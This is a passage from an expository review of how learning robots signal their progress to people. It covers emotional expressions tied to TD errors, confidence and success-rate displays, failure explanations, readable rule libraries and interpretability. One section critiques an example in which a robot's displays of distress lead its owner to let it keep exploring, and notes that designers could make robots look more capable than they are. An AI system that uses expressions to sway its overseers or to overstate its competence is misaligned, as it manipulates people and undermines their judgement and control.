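The people who misunderstood Simon's gestures gave examples that taught it nothing new 30% of the time, compared with 16% for those who saw no gestures. Chao and colleagues suggest that people without gestures worked through the possibilities systematically, while the others relied on a robot that seemed to be keeping track. With two people in a group, none of these differences is statistically significant, and the two who understood Simon may have been better teachers.

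Telling people what a signal means could prevent much of this confusion. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, studied robots that learn to sort objects into bins by watching a person. When the person picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin it predicts the object will go in. It moves at a speed proportional to its confidence, so at 90% confidence it moves at 90% of its maximum speed.

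The researchers tested the feedback online with 87 people and virtual learners, then in person with a PR2 robot that gave feedback through its gaze. They found that the feedback could improve both the teaching and people's estimates of what the robot knew. With the PR2, the benefits were stronger for people who had been told what its gaze meant. Without that information, some thought the robot was merely acknowledging them or looking where it needed to look.

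Huang and colleagues also simulated ideal teachers. When the robot could learn the task but started with the wrong expectations, feedback helped these teachers choose better examples. When the robot lacked a concept that the task required, no example could help, but feedback let the teachers notice that the robot would never succeed. The owner of the bedroom robot needs something similar but, unlike an ideal teacher, usually does not understand the learning algorithm.

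### Do the signals improve teaching?

The most direct test of the emotion theory found very little. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) had 61 adults teach three colours to NAO, a small humanoid robot. The person named a colour, the robot changed its eyes to red, green or blue, and the person said whether it was right. Twenty people taught a robot without emotions, and twenty taught one that expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases. For the remaining 21, the robot also said which colour it was hoping for or afraid of.

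The robots learned equally fast in all three groups, and the teachers chose colours in much the same way. Questionnaires about the robot and the experience showed no significant overall difference either. People did find the emotional robot more novel than the neutral one (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale), the only individual comparison that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

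The researchers conclude that such emotions neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. This goes too far, because with about twenty people per group they could reliably detect only large differences. Their explanation is more useful. The task was so simple that people could see what the robot knew without any emotions. People also had no reason to act on an emotion, since a robot that feared a colour still had to learn it. And because the person chose every colour, the robot never did anything people might have wanted to stop. A fair test would need a harder task, a robot that acts on its own, and emotions that help the teacher decide what to do.

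A robot exploring a house would meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet. If the robot shows distress over a broken vase, the owner learns that something went badly, which they can already see, but not how to help.

The way NAO expressed its errors may also have hidden some of the learning. NAO showed joy or distress only when the TD error was larger than 0.2 in size, so that it wouldn't react to trivial changes. With this threshold, the cleaning robot would show joy on its first sixteen arrivals at the exit but not on later ones. When value first spread back from the exit to the previous move, the error would be 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, too small to show. The threshold makes the robot less tiresome to watch, but it hides the kind of otherwise invisible progress that Insight is supposed to reveal.

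Hirschmanner, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transparency Methods in a Robot Word-Learning System*, tried more literal signals, such as showing the vocabulary on Pepper's tablet. *Unveiling the Learning Curve* reports that transparency did not improve significantly, but the longer people interacted with the robot, the more in control they felt and the more successfully they thought it was learning. Practice alone could explain both effects, since people tend to become more confident with any device with use.

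### Faces, words and knowing when to stop

Researchers at the University of Naples have tested whether people can tell when a robot has finished learning. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, 108 people watched by video link as a Furhat robot, which has an animated face projected onto its head, solved a small puzzle. It had to move two cubes between three pillars until they matched an arrangement the viewer had chosen. One group heard "inner speech", short remarks about the robot's learning progress. Another saw facial expressions, and a third saw faces for small errors and heard remarks for larger ones. Everyone had to press a stop button when they thought the robot had learned the best solution.

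People who heard the remarks pressed the button after fewer rounds of training than those who saw the faces (p = 0.046). The researchers take this as evidence that inner speech is more transparent, but pressing earlier is better only if the robot has finished learning. They found no significant difference between the groups in the gap between the press and the point when the Q-values settled. The study also had no silent robot for comparison, so it cannot show that either speech or faces worked better than nothing.

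Some of the remarks were also misleading. After a very large positive error, the robot could say, "WOW, exploring is good for me", even if it had been exploiting. After a slightly negative error, it could say, "I could have made a better choice". But a negative error means only that the result was worse than expected, and the robot may still have chosen the best move available. A spoken remark is easier to understand than a frown, but it is also more specific, so it can more easily be false.

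Viewers found the robot warmer when it combined speech and facial expressions than when it only spoke, and more awkward when it used only facial expressions than when it only spoke.

*Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours* describes an earlier Naples study by Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, in which 28 people played a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with a humanoid robot. The player chose a code of two coloured balls and rated each of the robot's guesses from −3 to 3. The robot showed joy or sadness at the rating with all players. With half of them, it also expressed hope or fear while pointing to its guess, depending on how certain it was.

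About three-quarters of the players with the more expressive robot thought it had learned from their feedback, compared with about half of the other players. With only fourteen people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

Hope in this study means almost the opposite of what it means in Broekens's theory. The Mastermind robot shows the most hope when its errors have fallen to zero and it is certain of its move. In Broekens's theory, hope is the expectation of a positive error, so it disappears when the robot expects no more errors. Someone who had learned to read one kind of robot would misread the other. Broekens and Chetouani recognise that robots will have to express themselves consistently, and they call for a standard framework.

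Even a standard might not suit everyone. Hilpert and colleagues warn that people from different cultures, and neurodivergent people, may interpret an "aha" moment differently. The Mastermind study is a poor guide to such differences because its players all came from one university's community.

### Signals that influence the teacher

Expressions can also change how people treat the robot, whether or not they understand them. Players in the Mastermind study gave the more expressive robot an average rating of 0.93 and the other 0.09. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider their hypothesis about kinder ratings confirmed, although the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

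If the effect is real, the harm depends on which guesses players rate too generously. Adding the same amount to every rating would leave the robot's ranking of the codes unchanged, because every guess has two balls and gets one rating. But if players were more generous when the robot looked frightened, they would raise the ratings of the guesses it was unsure about, including wrong ones. In a longer task, extra praise along the way could also encourage the robot to go in circles, like the dog that kept returning for more biscuits.

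Pity similarly influenced Simon's teachers. One teacher who understood the robot's requests told Chao and colleagues that he sometimes wanted to "disobey" it and sometimes "gave in" out of "pity". Another felt bad when she later learned that she had ignored its questions.

Broekens and Chetouani retell the bedroom story with a robot that expresses emotions. It looks happy while it explores, distressed when its owner leads it away, and frightened when the owner persists, so the owner lets go. They present this as a success because the robot had been learning something useful. But the owner may have wanted to go to bed, and the robot's expressions would still have reflected its TD errors accurately and been just as hard to resist. Hilpert and colleagues list manipulation among the risks of their signal. They sensibly want it to serve teaching rather than play on people's feelings, but an accurate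 signal of distress can still manipulate someone.

Even a faithful signal can lead people to trust a robot too much. Insight is highest when the robot's estimates most need correcting, so a visitor who took an "aha" expression as a sign of competence would trust the robot most when it was least reliable. Broekens and Chetouani also cite an experiment in which people preferred an expressive robot that made a mistake and tried to correct it over a more efficient robot that did not communicate. They see this as an argument for expressive robots, but it also suggests that expressiveness can make people accept poorer work.

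Designers can create such impressions without any learning. Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Gaze and Arm Motion Kinesics on a Humanoid’s Perceived Confidence*, asked 167 people online to imagine that they had taught a robot a physical task and were watching it practise. When the robot divided its gaze between the task and the teacher, it could seem more eager to learn. The speed and smoothness of its arm also changed how confident and attentive it appeared. *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers’ perceptions*, also based on 167 people, adds different kinds of pause and other impressions, such as calmness and skill.

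These findings could help a designer make an uncertain robot look uncertain, but they would work equally well for a manufacturer that wanted every robot to look keen and capable. A buyer could not tell the difference by watching, so the only real protection would be a way to check the robot's expressions against its records.

### Robots that have no TD error

All the signals based on TD errors require the robot to estimate values, and Broekens and Chetouani limit their proposal to methods that do so. This includes robots that plan with a model of the world, because a designer can calculate the error by subtracting the old value from the new one. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making successful actions more likely without storing a value for each, and those that keep no value estimates have no TD error to display.

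A vision-language-action model trained only to imitate demonstrations has neither rewards nor values. If it receives no further training, a blank face would be accurate, since the robot is not learning. Systems such as FIND and HIL-SERL do train value estimates on the real robot, so their designers could calculate a TD error after each step.

Even then, the error may not show when the robot is learning. In HIL-SERL, a separate program learns from batches of stored experience, so the robot may knock something over now and learn from it several times later, while it is doing something else. If several robots share a policy, one may improve because of an accident that another robot had in a different building. A display based on the latest step would show how unexpected that step was but miss much of the learning.

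Signals that show what the robot intends to do are easier to transfer. The signal Huang and colleagues tested needs only a predicted action and a probability, which many kinds of policy can supply. But the probability measures how sure the robot is, and the robot can be sure of a wrong action. For example, a robot that had wrongly learned to throw away reusable bottles would look straight at the bin and move towards it at full speed.

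## Explanations, summaries and records of what the robot has learned

A robot's gaze can show which way it is about to move, but an owner may also want to know why it broke a vase, what it will do in a room it has not cleaned before, and whether it learned anything from an accident. Answering these questions requires words, pictures or a readable file. Each question also requires different information from inside the robot, so a good answer to one may not help answer another.

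### Why did it fail?

Research on this question began with ordinary faults. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed people a simulated robot that had got stuck while moving objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each failure had one of six possible causes, including a hidden object and an object out of reach. Each person diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with one of four kinds of explanation or with none. If the object was hidden, the shortest explanation was only that the robot could not find it. Longer ones added the reason (something was blocking the view), the last step that had worked (the robot had finished scanning), or both.

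In a study of 70 people, explanations that gave the reason for a robot's failure improved diagnosis more than those that named only the failed action. They also helped people choose the right remedy more often than no explanation did. The fullest explanation worked best, and its advantage over no explanation was clearest when the pictures gave no clue to the cause, as with a software fault.

A picture doesn't show exploration either, but exploration was not one of the six causes. It would be easy to add for the cleaning robot, because the software already decides whether each move is random and would only have to store that decision. The robot could then tell its owner, "I had finished the dirt by the window and was trying a random move when I hit the vase." The owner could not have learned this from one collision. A curious robot would also need to store how much of the move's rating came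 from its curiosity bonus.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the explanations from the robot's internal state. The network chose exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time in an office it had not trained on. But the researchers had picked it as the best of ten networks by its score on the same office scenes, so it might do worse elsewhere. Wrong explanations from such a network also read as fluently as right ones. A second study with 41 people found no significant difference between the network's explanations and handwritten ones.

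Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, used a method that does not need anyone to label the causes of failures. For a robot that stacks cubes, it works like this:

1. A simulator drops one cube onto another 20,000 times, varying the position, the drop height and the colours at random.
2. A program works out which of these affect whether the upper cube stays in place. It found that position and height do, and colour does not.
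3. When a real attempt fails, the program searches for the smallest change that would have raised the predicted chance of success above 80%.
4. That change becomes the explanation.

In one example, the robot released a cube 5 centimetres up and 1.5 centimetres off centre, with a predicted success rate of 58%. A slightly lower release would have raised this to 91%, so the program's explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have raised the rate enough. The program gave the height as the cause only because its search reached that change first, and an owner could easily think the height was the only cause.

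The random variation in the first step is essential because, if the robot always dropped red cubes from higher up, the program could not determine whether height or colour made them fall. A robot that explores can therefore collect better evidence about why it fails than one that always does the same thing.

The predicted success rates matched those of real robots fairly well, with a score of 70% for stacking cubes and 72% for dropping a ball into a container, but Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did not test the explanations on people. The method also explains why the cube fell but not why the robot released it from that height, which could have been due to an experiment, a bad estimate or a slipping motor. An owner whose robot drives into a vase wants this second kind of explanation, because they already know why the vase broke.

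More recent work, such as *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024), combines explanations with attempts to solve the problem. In one of the study's stories, a user asks a robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter. Somebody else has told the robot to keep the counter clear because of wet paint, so it puts the groceries on the table and explains why. The 162 people who read such stories online reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot found an alternative and explained it than when it did neither. Every alternative came with some explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanation contributed. It also did not measure whether people could diagnose a failure. In a follow-up with a physical robot and 24 people, the best strategy depended on the type and severity of the risk.

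### Does it help to promise to learn?

A robot could also admit its mistake and promise to do better. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested this in their 2018 study *Is It My Looks?*, with 61 people at a US military school. In an online simulation, a robot scouted buildings and reported whether each was safe, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The robot correctly assessed 12 of the 15 buildings in each mission. Some versions admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. Some also gave a confidence level with each report.

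The promise made no significant difference to trust, understanding or decisions. But this is a weak test of whether learning repairs trust, because participants met a supposedly new robot in every mission and never saw whether it kept its promise. The cleaning robot in the corridor example could not honestly make such a promise after its first accident. It could truthfully say only that it had lowered the corridor's rating but still rated it higher than the detour, which would give the owner a good reason to move the vase.

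Stating confidence had a large effect:

| Measure | No confidence given | Confidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Followed the robot's advice | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Made the right decision | 69% | 85.1% |
| Identified the faulty parts | 41% | 28% |

Someone who always followed the robot would have been right about 80% of the time. Participants who did not know its confidence did worse, so they must often have overruled it when it was right. Participants did better with the confidence figures, because the robot was less confident when its sensors disagreed, which was when it made its mistakes.

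But the same participants became worse at identifying which robot parts needed repair, perhaps because the confidence figure gave them less reason to compare the sensors for themselves. An explanation can evidently help people decide what to do now but leave them understanding the fault less well. That would be a serious drawback for the owner of a learning robot, who has to choose between correcting it and sending it for repair.

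### What will it do?

Nobody can watch a robot in every situation, so a summary has to select a few. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Sandy Huang and colleagues proposed selecting those in which the choice of action matters most. For a robot with Q-values, a simple measure of this is the gap between the best action and the average one:

$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

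where |A| is the number of actions. Suppose that on bare floor the cleaning robot's four moves have Q-values of 0.60, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.54. The gap is 0.03, so it hardly matters which way the robot goes. Beside a vase, the values might be 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 and −0.90, for a gap of about 0.40. A summary of the ten largest gaps would probably include several places beside vases and very little bare floor. Each picture would also show the move the robot prefers there.

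In Huang and colleagues' user studies, seeing these states helped people decide whether to use a policy and when to take over from it. The summary can also show what a robot has not learned. After its first accident, the cleaning robot rates the move into the vase at −0.1. If the other three moves are still at zero, the gap is only 0.025, and the vase would not appear in the summary. An owner who noticed the omission would know to keep the vase out of reach, but noticing a missing picture is harder than understanding one that is shown.

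The summary describes what the robot does when it uses what it has learned. It omits the random moves the robot makes to explore, and it becomes outdated as the robot keeps learning.

In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues call this kind of summary explicit communication, because software turns what the robot has learned into something made for people to read. They contrast it with implicit communication, where people infer what the robot has learned from how it behaves while asking for feedback. For example, a robot learning to assemble a chair might demonstrate two movements and ask which is better. If the robot picks up the chair leg correctly both times but carries it to different places, the teacher can infer that it has learned to grasp the leg but not yet where the leg goes.

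A person could also learn a robot's policy by correcting wrong answers, as students do in mathematics. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested this with 39 people and two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package, avoiding mud where the detour was short enough. Coloured shapes represented the mud and other features so that participants could not rely on common sense.

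All participants watched the robot take its best routes and then predicted its route in new layouts. One group only made predictions, and a second also explained them. A third group first saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan based the wrong routes on mistakes people often made in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud when going around it would have been better.

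Participants' predictions did not reliably improve. The groups did about equally well immediately afterwards, and again when 30 of the 39 people returned about a day later. The thesis concludes that wrong examples and explanations improve memory of the policy, because the two groups that used them gave slightly more correct answers on the second test and the control group gave fewer. However, chance could easily have produced these differences (p = 0.59). Only 8 of the 13 people in the explanation-only group came back, so those who remembered least may have dropped out.

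The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who had to give them, 15 mostly reasoned about the penalty the robot received for each feature, and these 15 generally predicted better than those who tried to copy earlier routes. This suggests that showing people the robot's rewards and penalties might help, although people who predicted better may simply have found it easier to put their reasoning into words.

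Wrong examples might suit an exploring robot particularly well, because it produces them constantly. If the cleaning robot labelled each random move and then showed the move it would normally make, its owner could learn its policy from these experiments. Without the labels, the owner would learn the wrong policy from the same moves.

### How likely is it to succeed?

Most people would find a probability of success easier to use than a Q-value. Francisco Cruz and colleagues proposed that a learning robot should explain its actions in terms of that probability, for example by saying that it turned left because turning left gave it the best chance of reaching its goal.

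The robot cannot simply read this probability from its Q-values. In the cleaning robot's table, a value of 0.51 could mean that the robot is certain to reach the exit in fourteen moves, or that it has a 51% chance of reaching it on the next move and will otherwise get nothing. One of Cruz and colleagues' solutions is to keep a second table, which the robot updates alongside the first:

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\varphi + P(s',a') - P(s,a)\,\big]$$

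Here φ is 1 if the move completes the task and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated chance of success from the next move, or 0 if the run is over. There is no discount factor, so distant successes count in full.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the robot's experience. If the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, a robot that has tried the final move to the exit ten times and succeeded every time will report a 65% chance of success for that move. An owner could wrongly conclude that the robot fails one time in three. Reporting the number of attempts as well would prevent that.

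Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied what people do with such figures. Robot foundation models are large models, including many vision-language-action models, that are meant to let a robot perform a wide range of tasks. Their owners will therefore ask for tasks that nobody has tested. The researchers recruited 112 people online and kept the data of 101. Each person saw 16 tasks from published evaluations, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator, with different combinations of four kinds of information:

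| Information | Example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate for this task | The robot expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Likely failure in this task | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Past success rate in a similar task | It succeeded 4 times in 5 | 84% |
| Past failure in a similar task | It grasped the can, then stopped | 71% |

People then predicted whether the robot would succeed and watched a video of an attempt. Each kind of information made them feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate made their predictions more accurate, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants because the researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. But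 the "estimates" were the tasks' real success rates, and a robot at home would have less accurate ones.

When people were most confident that the robot would succeed, it succeeded only about 76% of the time on average. That rate is acceptable for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as tidying cushions, but not for carrying fragile objects such as vases.

Participants disagreed about which figures to trust. Thirty-one preferred results from real attempts and 30 preferred estimates for the task at hand. Nineteen said past results were useful only if the tasks were similar enough. Results from a few real attempts are also imprecise, since a robot that succeeded in four out of five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

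Descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable with the robot, but they should not have to, because someone who knows that a robot may drop a vase can be ready to catch it. Sheidlower and colleagues questioned 14 people who were watching a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. Some wanted to know how bad a failure would be, including one who was worried about a ceramic tile floor. Others asked how fast the robot worked and how much space it took up. A few of the online participants also wanted to know how well the robot learned.

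Success rates are harder to interpret for a learning robot, because they change and depend on what the robot was trying to do. The arm in the FIND system practised its weakest tasks most often, so its overall success rate during practice understated its ability. An owner deciding whether to ask for help with the dishes needs the recent success rate for that task with exploration switched off, but needs the rate with exploration switched on when deciding whether to stay in the room while the robot practises.

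### What has it misunderstood?

A robot may also be good at pursuing the wrong goal. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied robots that learn their reward from human demonstrations. Suppose someone shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright every time, but pass a laptop at different distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases:

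$$P(\tau \mid \theta,\beta)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

This is the probability of demonstrating the movement τ. For each feature *i*, such as distance from the laptop, φ is the feature's value for that movement, θ is how much the person cares about the feature, and β is how carefully they demonstrate it. If β is zero, the term disappears whatever θ is, so the demonstrations contain no information about how much the person cares about that feature.

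The robot can still detect that a demonstrator overlooked a feature. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who did or did not pay attention to that feature. If the distance to the laptop varies too much, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for more demonstrations. It then relies mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest.

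In simulation, the robot needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the right reward when it asked these questions than when it asked about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm by hand. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour.

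The difference is statistically significant, but it was not due to the wording of the question alone. The robot gave the new demonstrations special weight only when it had named a feature, because otherwise it had no information about what people were concentrating on. When the researchers used the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weights, the reward still got worse when the robot named a feature. The question therefore seems to help mainly because the robot can use it to interpret the answer.

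This works only if the robot asks about the right feature. In the user study it always did, because the researchers had chosen the feature. A robot that named the wrong one would give extra weight to demonstrations with little new information about the real problem.

People did not find the questions that named a feature significantly less work. Five preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. But those who saw only the behaviour often misjudged which feature the robot had neglected.

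If the cleaning robot learned its reward this way, it could ask how to treat vases after its owner had steered it past them at varying distances. It could ask this only if its designer had included "distance to the nearest vase" in its list of features.

### What did it learn from its mistakes?

In RAX, the system that *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* introduced in October 2026, the robot keeps what it learns in a form people can read. A general-purpose language model controls the robot, and its internal numbers never change. Everything new goes into programs and notes:

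1. The agent receives an instruction, such as putting a banana in an air fryer, and a limited number of attempts. It sometimes also gets pictures of the goal.
2. At first it chooses each movement itself, using cameras and force sensors to check the result.
3. Once it succeeds, it writes a program that repeats its decisions, divided into stages. The program checks conditions before each stage and results afterwards.
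4. If a stage fails, the agent revises that stage and notes which approaches did not work.
5. It then runs the program in a new arrangement of objects. If the program meets something it cannot handle, it stops and hands control back to the agent.
6. A program that succeeds without supervision goes into a library, together with the conditions for using it and a record of the successful run.

The agent's first success with the air fryer took 72 minutes of computing, not counting the robot's movements. The finished program needed about 18 seconds. Later sessions can build on the library. For example, a robot that had to tidy an office reused programs for moving a bucket and a box after changing about 25 of more than 1,200 lines.

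The collision with a cabinet, mentioned earlier, was one of three accidents on real robots that led to new rules:

| What happened | Rule the agent adopted | Where the remedy came from |
|---|---|---|
| While turning, the robot swung its base into a cabinet | Check the area the base will sweep before every move | The agent |
| Lifting a bucket from a squat overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot | Stand up before lifting | The human operator |
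| An unusual arm posture drove an elbow into a camera | Use natural postures and keep the arm away from cameras | The agent |

The response to the wrist accident is an example of effective user control. The operator corrected the robot once, and the agent stored the correction as a rule for later programs. With HIL-SERL, where an operator takes over the controls, the robot would have learned from a similar correction by replaying it many times, and nobody could have looked up what it had learned.

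The agent can also send the operator requests. When a board kept shifting while the robot tried to insert pegs, the agent asked the operator to tape it down. After the camera accident, the agent refused to pick up a banana because the robot's forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the same camera, and it asked the operator to move the banana. An operator who knew about the accident could easily understand the refusal.

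The agent made other requests to test its own program. It asked the operator to move and turn the air fryer between runs, by up to 7 centimetres and 18 degrees. The program succeeded without help in every new position except one, where the agent found and corrected two errors. Such requests let the operator anticipate the robot's exploration and agree to it, but they also give the operator more work.

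### Does a readable rule explain the behaviour?

According to the paper, people can inspect and verify what RAX has learned. This claim is easiest to defend for the programs. If a program checks the area around the base before every turn and cancels the turn when something is in the way, that check helps control the robot's movement, so a reader who finds it has found a real cause of the behaviour. An explanation produced afterwards may not identify a real cause.

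A note in plain language is less certain to affect what the robot does, because the agent has to read the note and apply it when it writes the next program. A language model may overlook an instruction or interpret it differently than a human reader would. The refusal to reach past the camera suggests that the agent did apply that rule. A stronger test would be to remove the rule, put a cardboard box where the cabinet stood, and see whether the robot hits it. If the robot still avoided the box, something other than the rule would be responsible.

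Programs can also fail to show how important decisions are made. RAX's programs sometimes send an image to another AI model to identify an object. The code shows what the program does with the answer but not how the model reached it. If the model mistakes a vase for a bin, the robot can break the vase even if every line of the program is correct.

A rule can describe a robot's behaviour accurately and still be a bad lesson. After one collision with a camera, the agent gave up unusual arm postures in general, though some may be safe and a task in a cramped cupboard may require one. The owner can at least read this rule and relax it. If a robot learned to avoid the bedroom because somebody kept leading it out, that lesson would be stored only as a lower Q-value, and the owner would have no written rule to delete.

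The experiments with RAX measure how well the robots perform, so they do not show whether people can predict a robot's behaviour from its rules. An engineer could probably follow 1,200 lines of code with some effort, but most owners would understand only a sentence such as "stand up before lifting" and would have to trust that it matched the code.

Readable programs can outperform neural policies. On seven simulated tasks, including sweeping blocks and plugging in a charger, RAX's programs scored 78.3% on average, compared with 24.9% for the best neural policy on the benchmark's public ranking. However, they scored below 50% on two tasks.

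### Looking inside a neural policy

When a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model learns from hitting a cabinet, training slightly changes a very large number of the model's internal values. None of these values is labelled "cabinet", and they also affect how the robot picks up cups. An engineer can store copies of the network from before and after the accident but cannot compare them line by line to find what the robot learned.

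Narayan mentions two established tools for making such networks easier to understand. A heat map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the robot drove into a vase and the map did not highlight the vase, a perception error would be a plausible explanation. If the map did highlight the vase, it would not show whether the network was steering the robot around the vase or towards it. The other tool is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions trained to imitate the network. People can read the tree, but it is a different program and may produce different outputs from the network in the unusual situations that cause accidents.

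In newer methods, researchers change the network's internal activity and observe the effect. Häon and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found patterns of activity that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction. When they strengthened these patterns, the robot's movements changed accordingly, in simulation and on a real arm. This is better evidence than a heat map, because it shows that the pattern affects what the robot does. But knowing which pattern makes a robot move faster does not provide a list of everything it has learned to avoid, or show which accident led it to avoid each thing.

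The most informative test of a particular failure may be to rerun the policy on edited camera images, which doesn't require examining the network's internals. If the robot has saved its images and the version of the policy it was using, an engineer can use them to repeat the test for an exploratory failure, then edit the vase out of the images and run the policy again. If the policy chooses the same move both times, the robot was not responding to the vase. If it steers away only when the vase is in the images, the robot had learned to avoid the vase, and the collision had another cause, such as a random move or a worn wheel.
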